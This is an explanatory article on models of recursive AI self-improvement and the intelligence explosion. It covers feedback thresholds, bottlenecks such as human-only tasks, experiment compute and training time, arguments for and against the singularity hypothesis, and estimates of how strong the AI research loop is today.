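Suppose a is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. If half of the gain survives the development process, R is 0.8. If three quarters survives, R is 1.2. A company could raise the share from half to three quarters by finding a quicker way to review code written by AI, without improving the AI itself. Two companies with the same model could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, which is why Burtsev argues that it doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence.

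A laboratory can cross the threshold with human researchers still involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. Even a fully automated laboratory could have a low χ if most of its results failed their tests. χ can also fall as AI produces more, because reviewers and experimental equipment may not keep up, so a laboratory that crossed the threshold might later fall back below it.

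The crossing can also come before any visible speed-up. Just above the threshold, an extra gain grows at a yearly rate of approximately

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current speed of progress and τ (tau) is the time an improvement takes to come back as faster research. At R = 1 this rate is zero, and it rises smoothly from there. Suppose AI becomes three times as good at research each year, σ is 0.5, and the delay is six months. If R is 1.1, an extra gain grows by only about 4 percent a year, and needs about 16 years to double. No chart of model releases could reveal an effect that small.

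Rapid progress isn't reliable evidence of a crossing either. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up research without changing R, because it multiplies the feedback and the growing difficulty by the same factor. More computing could raise R indirectly, for instance by letting a company test more of the AI's ideas. To settle the question, companies would have to measure a, χ and σ inside their own research departments over several development cycles.

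Even with R well above 1, the length of the development cycle limits the amplification. Each cycle multiplies an extra gain by at most R, so the gain can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, however much hardware and labor a company adds. At R = 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 21 percent a year. Cutting the cycle to two months would raise it to 77 percent. A company trying to speed up the loop would eventually gain more from shorter cycles than from more chips.

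### How long the amplification lasts

R can fall back below 1 because σ rises as a research approach nears its limits, although a new approach could start the process again. Burtsev simulates this with a single approach that runs out gradually. Capability goes from 0 today to 1 at the limit, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, the simulation reaches AGI in 2050. The cases below differ only in the recursive gain.

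| Recursive gain, a | R at the start | Highest R | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 53 years |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12 years |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 5 months |

With a gain of 3, R barely passes 1 and falls back below 1 before AGI, yet the time from AGI to superintelligence drops from 72 years to 12. Even with a gain of 0.5, when R never comes near 1, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback.

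These cases complicate the comparison with a uranium pile. Crossing R = 1 changes what happens to a small extra gain, but strong feedback can greatly change the timetable while R is still below 1 or barely above it. A forecaster who assumes feedback starts to matter only at the threshold will expect its effects too late. The dates are mainly illustrative, because Burtsev had no data to estimate the recursive gain, the rise in χ or the shape of the frontier, and chose values that would show different kinds of behavior.

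### Two laboratories can cross together

Companies also learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, so each company can be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it.

Take two laboratories. For every unit of extra improvement in one of them, the next development cycle brings 0.7 units of further improvement in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Suppose laboratory A makes an unexpected improvement of one unit:

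| Cycles completed | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Both together | Laboratory A if isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.24 |

Alone, laboratory A has a reproduction number of 0.7, and the improvement fades. With the exchange, the total grows by 10 percent every cycle, so the joint reproduction number is 1.1. Mathematicians call this number the network's spectral radius, the factor by which gains eventually multiply each cycle.

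An observer inside laboratory A would see the extra gain shrink for two cycles before it grew. Even careful measurement of one company's feedback could therefore give the wrong answer for the industry.

The exchange raises the joint number only if it runs in both directions. If B learned from A but A learned nothing from B, the number would stay at 0.7, because no improvement would return to the laboratory that made it. For two laboratories like these, the joint number is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two transfer rates. If A passed on 0.4 and B passed back only 0.1, the joint number would be 0.9. A secretive laboratory can therefore keep the pair below the threshold while benefiting from the other's openness.

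Burtsev's simulations of competition give a similar result. The time from AGI to superintelligence is 2.8 years when three research groups share their advances freely and 6.1 years when three closed laboratories share little, even though the closed laboratories put in 25 percent more research effort. The inputs are again illustrative. They also assume that the groups have made different advances, since sharing adds nothing when two laboratories have already found the same tricks.

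### Whether greater intelligence brings greater design ability

All these conditions depend on better AI being better at AI research. Chalmers made that assumption explicit in 2010, in an argument with three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, which Chalmers calls AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

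"Soon" means within decades, and the argument sets aside disasters and deliberate decisions to stop. The third step assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability (the proportionality thesis). In Burtsev's terms, this roughly means that R never falls below 1. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the last, so R would be 0.5.

To support the thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

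Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this comparison in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it samples a single, favorable moment, since Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

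The objection about a single moment is sound. The growth equation does not require λ and β to stay constant, so a value of r measured today may not hold ten doublings later.

Thorstad's example is human population growth, the same loop that Davidson and colleagues use. A well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic growth fit the historical record well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But r did not stay above 1, and the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

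Thorstad also argues more generally that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and only an enormous increase in labor and money kept Moore's law going. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the threshold depends on whether β is greater than λ. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that time. An eighteen-fold increase in effort over 21 doublings is only about 15 percent more effort per doubling, and AI researchers running on the improved chips would have gained far more than that. So Thorstad's example of diminishing returns is also an example of r well above 1. (Part of the effort was spending on equipment, which extra thinking can't replace, and progress may be harder near the physical limits of chips.)

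Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, such as in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one. Neither scale can settle whether the loop would sustain itself, because that depends on how much research a given amount of computing can do.

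Counting research labor instead of intelligence also avoids the confusion Thorstad found in the Turing example, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. Ord regards this model as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. These arguments only partly answer Thorstad's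 demand for sustained growth. Ten doublings would be a thousandfold gain even if r then fell below 1, but defenders of the weak version still have to show that r will stay above 1 for that long.

A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* objected to counting AI researchers. Doubling computing power might double the number of copies, but the copies are identical, whereas each new human colleague brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary researcher called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all of Ava's blind spots.

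The growth equation shows how much this disagreement matters. Let research labor grow as (C × A)^γ, where γ (gamma) is 1 if copies add labor in full proportion and lower if they don't. The condition for acceleration becomes γ × λ/β > 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the loop accelerates only if γ is above two thirds, which means doubling the number of copies must increase effective labor by at least 59 percent. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is close to 1. An AI company could test this by giving the same research problem and the same total budget to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model, and to equally large teams of different models.

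## Checking what would stop or slow the loop

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI labor is all that research needs. AI research also needs people for the work AI can't do, computing power for experiments, and time to train each new model. A loop that meets the condition could still stall for lack of any of these. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add two more possible bottlenecks, training data and the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

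### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 36 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week. The researcher can now spend all 40 hours on the tasks that used to take the other four. If every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the researcher completes ten times as many projects, and adding more AI can't raise that number, however cheap or fast it is.

Research is usually more flexible than that. A team with little time to choose its experiments carefully can partly compensate by running more. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to Burtsev's σ). At σ = 0, doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, and substitution gets easier as σ rises.

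Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling on research when AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is below 1:

1. Give the automated tasks unlimited AI labor, so that they no longer hold anything up.
2. Spread the human labor, L, over the remaining tasks. Each gets L/(1 − α).
3. Combine the tasks using the standard formula, which raises the input to each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ, adds up the results, and raises the total to the power σ/(σ − 1). Because the first power is negative, the automated tasks add nothing to the total.
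4. The human-only tasks then give the ceiling, L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human-only output | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | About 49 million times |

The value 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Tadepalli allows for values from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the ceiling for 90 percent automation is about 760,000. So nobody can yet say whether human-only tasks would stop the loop early or hardly matter.

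Getting close to a high ceiling also takes a lot of AI labor. At 90 percent automation and σ = 0.61, research output rises 11-fold with AI labor equal to ten times the human workforce, 68-fold with a hundred times, and about 210-fold with a thousand times. Progress speeds up by less than output does, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, even 370 times the output makes progress only 35 times as fast.

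### Why "full automation" is a poor trigger

Many forecasts date the start of the explosion to the day AI research becomes fully automated, but they define full automation differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company says has not happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues define automatability as AI matching human researchers' improvements at equal cost. They note that people might keep their research jobs even then.

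In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden concede that full automation is a vague term, because it could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. They define it as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. An AI could meet Anthropic's definition years before a company could afford that many copies.

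How much the last few tasks matter also depends on how much AI labor is available. In Tadepalli's model, research output can never exceed what all the human and AI labor combined could produce. If AI supplies nine times as much labor as people do, the limit is ten times human-only output. The company reaches that limit once 90 percent of tasks are automated, so automating the other 10 percent adds nothing. With a million times as much AI labor as human labor, automating the last 1 percent of tasks could make an enormous difference.

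Acceleration doesn't require full automation either. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, but progress still accelerates if the human-only share shrinks fast enough and AI labor grows fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the share has probably been shrinking fast enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of only 13 percent of tasks automated, but that figure assumes a σ of 1, which removes the ceiling.

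Even a fully automated loop slows down if r is below 1. A forecaster should ask what share of research time still needs a person, how fast that share is shrinking, and how much AI labor is available to do the rest.

### What the shadow evaluations found

The tasks that only humans can do still seem to include choosing what to investigate and judging whether the result is any good. The most direct evidence on AI research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent tries to answer the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who spent months answering that question for the paper then grade the agent's attempt.

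The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was designed for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for graphics processors, and full access to the web. Its papers scored 2 and 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

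The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the method it had been looking for did not exist. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would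 probably not have helped.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The surveyed colleagues had given a median 30 percent chance that a paper would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true chance, both papers would still fail about half the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. It failed in similar ways, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

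Later tests had mixed results. In October, *Into the Unknown* (2026) reported on 15 open problems set by 10 scientists in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Agents readily produced what looked like papers, but none met the standard of the scientist who had set the problem. In METR's November assessment, newer models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful. But the autumn's mathematical proofs were far beyond what Opus 4.8 could do, and agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. The clearest gains came on problems that people had already chosen. A pass-or-fail standard can also hide improvement, as the 50-step task did, so the scores on repeated shadow evaluations would be more informative than the number of acceptable papers.

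Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of AI development consists of improving a number that a computer can check, such as the speed of a training program. If AI speeds up only that kind of work, the result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. Progress on that stage would look explosive, but the total cost would fall by only about half, and it couldn't fall much further until somebody improved the other stage.

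### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training runs of released models used 10 percent.

Extra AI researchers could reduce the need for experiments by designing them better or learning more from small ones. In that case, labor and computing power are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If every promising idea eventually needs a large test that thinking can't replace, they are complements, with an elasticity below 1.

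*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for the loop when the amount of hardware is fixed. If labor and computing power are substitutes, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as before. If they are complements, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

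To estimate the elasticity, they looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by buying much more of it per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The 27 yearly observations gave two very different answers:

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
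| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10, indistinguishable from zero | Near-perfect complements |

Both estimates describe the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they needed such experiments.

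The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of frontier-sized experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. That ratio is 27 times as high, though the sources may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

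Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs grow together, the loop can accelerate even if they are perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu accept this, but only if both kinds of efficiency improve fast enough. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are models that have already been trained, so efficiency could improve faster for one than for the other, and the slower improvement would limit the loop. Assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months also lowers their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

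That reply doesn't help if experiments must keep growing with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu suggest a way around this, which Davidson accepts. A company could stop making its models larger for a while and, as efficiency improved, run more and more experiments at that size. This should work as long as the lessons from those experiments carry over to whatever the company builds next.

Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests hardware matters less than its share of the budget implies. Even so, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that 900 times as much research labor would make software progress eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32 times. By this estimate, the shortage of experiments would cancel most of the benefit of the added labor, but the speed-up would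 still be large.

A company could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by giving identical AI research teams different amounts of hardware. It could also compare teams that have the same hardware but different amounts of labor. If a team with ten times the labor makes hardly any more progress, experiments are the bottleneck.

### Training time

A better training method does not help the loop until it has produced a better model. If a leading model takes three months to train, and each generation has to wait for the last, a company gets at most four generations a year. AI researchers can keep making discoveries during those months, but only with the abilities they already have.

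Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software became 16 times as efficient, or doubled in efficiency four times, a company could use two doublings to cut a three-month run to about three weeks and the other two to give the new model four times as much effective training compute. New generations would arrive sooner, but each would improve by less than if all the gains had gone into the model. Forethought simulated this choice and reached the same broad conclusion as in its main model. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast.

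Developers can improve an AI without a long training run by adjusting the existing model with a shorter round of training, or by improving its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. An AI could redesign its own scaffold in seconds. But Ord expects a loop of such redesigns to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A forecaster who relies on fast cycles therefore needs to show that those cycles can keep producing large gains.

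### Generation time and the vertical jump

In the most extreme forecasts, AI progress becomes vertical at some date. These forecasts usually rest on an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to a power of A, the level of AI. If the power is above 1, A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this date is a consequence of the formula, so a superexponential trend need not have one.

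Take this alternative:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A does, so growth is superexponential. To find out whether A reaches infinity, we add up the time needed for each small step upward, which is the integral of 1/(A log A). The sum has no limit, so A never gets there. It follows a double exponential instead:

A(t) = A0^(e^t)

Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date.

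Ord can imagine such a formula applying if AI researchers learn from each other, so that each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He concedes that only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way. Raising A to the power 1.001 is enough to make it reach infinity at a finite date again.

The range becomes much wider once the model includes the generation time, which is how long each cycle of improvement takes. In the usual equations, every improvement feeds back instantly, whereas a real AI improves in steps. Suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A squared. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one unit of time. In steps, A is 2 after one cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If every cycle takes the same time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no rate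 of improvement per cycle can produce a vertical jump.

Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
2. The improvements from all those cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

The ever-faster AI designers in the argument that Chalmers quotes meet the first condition, because each cycle takes half as long as the last. A would then become infinite even if each cycle added the same small amount. But if the cycles take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, their lengths shrink toward zero while their total grows without limit. A thousand cycles would take about seven and a half years, and a million would take more than 14. A would then never become infinite, however much each cycle added.

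In practice, generation times have a minimum. Ord estimates that they range from seconds for scaffolds to months for the main stage of training and decades for new chip-making tools. AI might shorten all of them considerably, but some steps will always take time.

A floor on cycle time would keep the accelerating loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 from reaching infinity, which it would otherwise do in about 93 months. Suppose each doubling takes one cycle, and no cycle can be shorter than six months. The doubling time then falls from 12 months to six over the first five doublings and stays there. By month 93, AI has improved about 6,800-fold. That is an enormous gain, but the curve has become an ordinary exponential with no vertical stretch.

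Ord suggests that an explosion could go through three phases. Growth would be superexponential while automation shortened the cycles, then exponential at a much faster rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally slower as AI approached some limit on its abilities. Burtsev's limit of ln(R)/τ also depends on cycle length. Tadepalli's ceiling or a shortage of experiments could end the first phase earlier.

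A large jump remains possible. If each cycle improves AI by 50 percent, shortening the cycle from a year to a month raises annual growth from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold, so each year brings as much progress as 12 years did before. A continuous model could still be a good guide while the cycles are getting shorter, but the date at which it reaches infinity is not a prediction of when the jump will come.

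Early data could not confirm that a jump will be vertical. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent could be the start of a hyperbola, but they could also keep rising by ten points a month, in which case the trend would never reach infinity. Ord shows that the outcome depends on how the whole process behaves as AI improves, so measurements over a limited period are only weak evidence. Some measures, such as the time horizon, can also reach infinity without any explosion.

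Anyone who forecasts a near-vertical jump should therefore say how short the cycle can become and how much each cycle will add. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the later stage that rewards models for correct answers. If those times stop falling while AI keeps improving by the same percentage per cycle, growth will be exponential, though possibly very fast.

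## Estimating how strong the loop is now

Published estimates of the loop's strength range from about a tenth of what self-sustaining acceleration requires to well above that threshold. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers ask whether the loop would sustain itself once AI does all the research, while others ask whether it does so today, when people still do much of the work.

### Inferring r from past research

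AIs doing research would face the same diminishing returns that human researchers have faced, so past progress offers some evidence about the future loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to estimate the return ratio r, which must be above 1 for AI progress to accelerate.

Eth and Davidson's simplest calculation covers all kinds of computer algorithms. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. They advise taking this figure with an "especially large grain of salt", rightly, because most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm.

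Image recognition provides better evidence. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this progress with the number of researchers in the field and estimated an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave estimates of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

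Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments:

1. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster running multiply the gains from better training, which could double r.
2. Software progress also brings new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which could double it again. At this point their best guess was 1 to 4.
3. Past researchers had more hardware every year, and a loop running on fixed hardware would not. This lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

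These adjustments are judgments, and each is larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold. The final range also covers very different futures, since each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last at r = 0.5 and about 30 percent less time than the last at r = 2.

The weakest assumption is that headcount measures research effort. If r was 1.4 and efficiency doubled every nine months, the number of researchers doubled about once a year. But each researcher also had more computing power every year. If research effort, counting both researchers and computing, tripled each year, r would be about 0.8.

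### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues used elasticities to try to measure the loop as it works today. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose making algorithms 1 percent more efficient makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and making AI 1 percent more capable makes researchers find improvements 0.8 percent faster. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

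The elasticities of different loops add together. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, because past discoveries help with some problems and use up the easy solutions to others. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, because the improvements must grow faster than the efficiency they add to.

This rule agrees with the condition derived from Ord's equation. In that equation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI labor is λ, so their sum is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

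To apply the rule to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

| Factor | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress for a given growth in research effort, which is r | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year |
| Capability gained from more efficient software | 4.5 ECI points per doubling | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing |
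| Research effort gained per ECI point | Must be at least 15% | Little direct evidence |

The 15 percent follows from the other two rows. With r at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer. Doubling efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, so a gain of that size must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

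Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas a loop at the threshold would have required roughly tenfold growth over the same range. On these figures, the loop has a little under 60 percent of the strength required to reach the threshold.

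The 9 percent estimate depends almost entirely on one survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and they think the gain per point has been rising. Suppose the first 12 points raised productivity by half and the last four supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9 percent, but the last four points would have raised productivity by about 28 percent each, well past the threshold. Repeating the survey with every new model would show whether the gain per point had risen in this way.

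The value of r could also be wrong, because Cunningham and colleagues assumed that agents still made up a small part of research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents now make up a large part of spending, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and r is below 1 unless efficiency is also improving faster to match.

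### Two conditions that must both hold

Tadepalli asks whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually produce self-sustaining acceleration. That would require AI to keep taking over tasks from people and to keep using less computing power per task. Without those efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips spread over more tasks would do no more work in total.

Each condition has its own return ratio, and both must be above 1. Capability returns measure how fast the ceiling set by human-only tasks rises. Tadepalli estimates them as follows:

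1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year.
2. Better software accounts for 46 percent of that growth and larger training runs for the rest. Software alone would have given about 2.4-fold growth.
3. METR's timed tasks suggest that every doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The human-only share would therefore fall by about 70 percent a year.
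4. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, that raises the ceiling about 20-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings.
5. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings.

Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives capability returns of about 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The third step is the least reliable because it uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the calculation includes tasks longer than one hour, AI takes over only about 30 percent of the remaining work with each doubling, and capability returns fall to about 1.4.

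Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance, giving half the weight to the first. The last column shows what each estimate would imply by itself.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
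| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate is closest to the quantity the model uses, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. But it is based on a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and the researchers inferred efficiency from prices.

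The last estimate casts doubt on all the calculations so far. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, while those that did not depend on scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

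If most algorithmic progress needs ever-larger training runs, a loop on fixed hardware could run out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms bring no benefit until training runs grow large enough. However, today's training runs are already enormous, and nobody knows how many improvements remain to be found at this size.

The estimate also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff. Adding computing for experiments raises the growth in research effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80 and moves the result across the threshold.

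To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent in the first row as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it is a share of simulations with inputs chosen to cover the published evidence. Different input ranges would have given a different share. The model also leaves out computing for experiments, which could be one of the main bottlenecks.

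The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement would help most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

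Tadepalli's result is consistent with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because his conditions describe where the trends lead after AI has taken over much more of the work. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all of it. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if AI did all the research and doubling efficiency doubled the research done, the last two factors would multiply to 1 and only r would matter. Their product is now less than 0.6, even with the generous survey figure. The loop could therefore be below the threshold now and cross it later as AI took over more of the research, even if r stayed the same.

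### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

The most likely explanation is that the calculations treat the uplift differently. Cunningham and colleagues counted a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort, though they acknowledge that the real gain would be smaller because research also needs computing power. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and elsewhere in their paper they assume that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending. Under that assumption, quadrupling the staff's work multiplies research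 effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

The table shows how strong the loop would be under each treatment if the uplift built up over the same 16 ECI points. The threshold is 1.

| Uplift from AI | Counted as a gain in all research effort | Counted as a gain in labor only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.09 |
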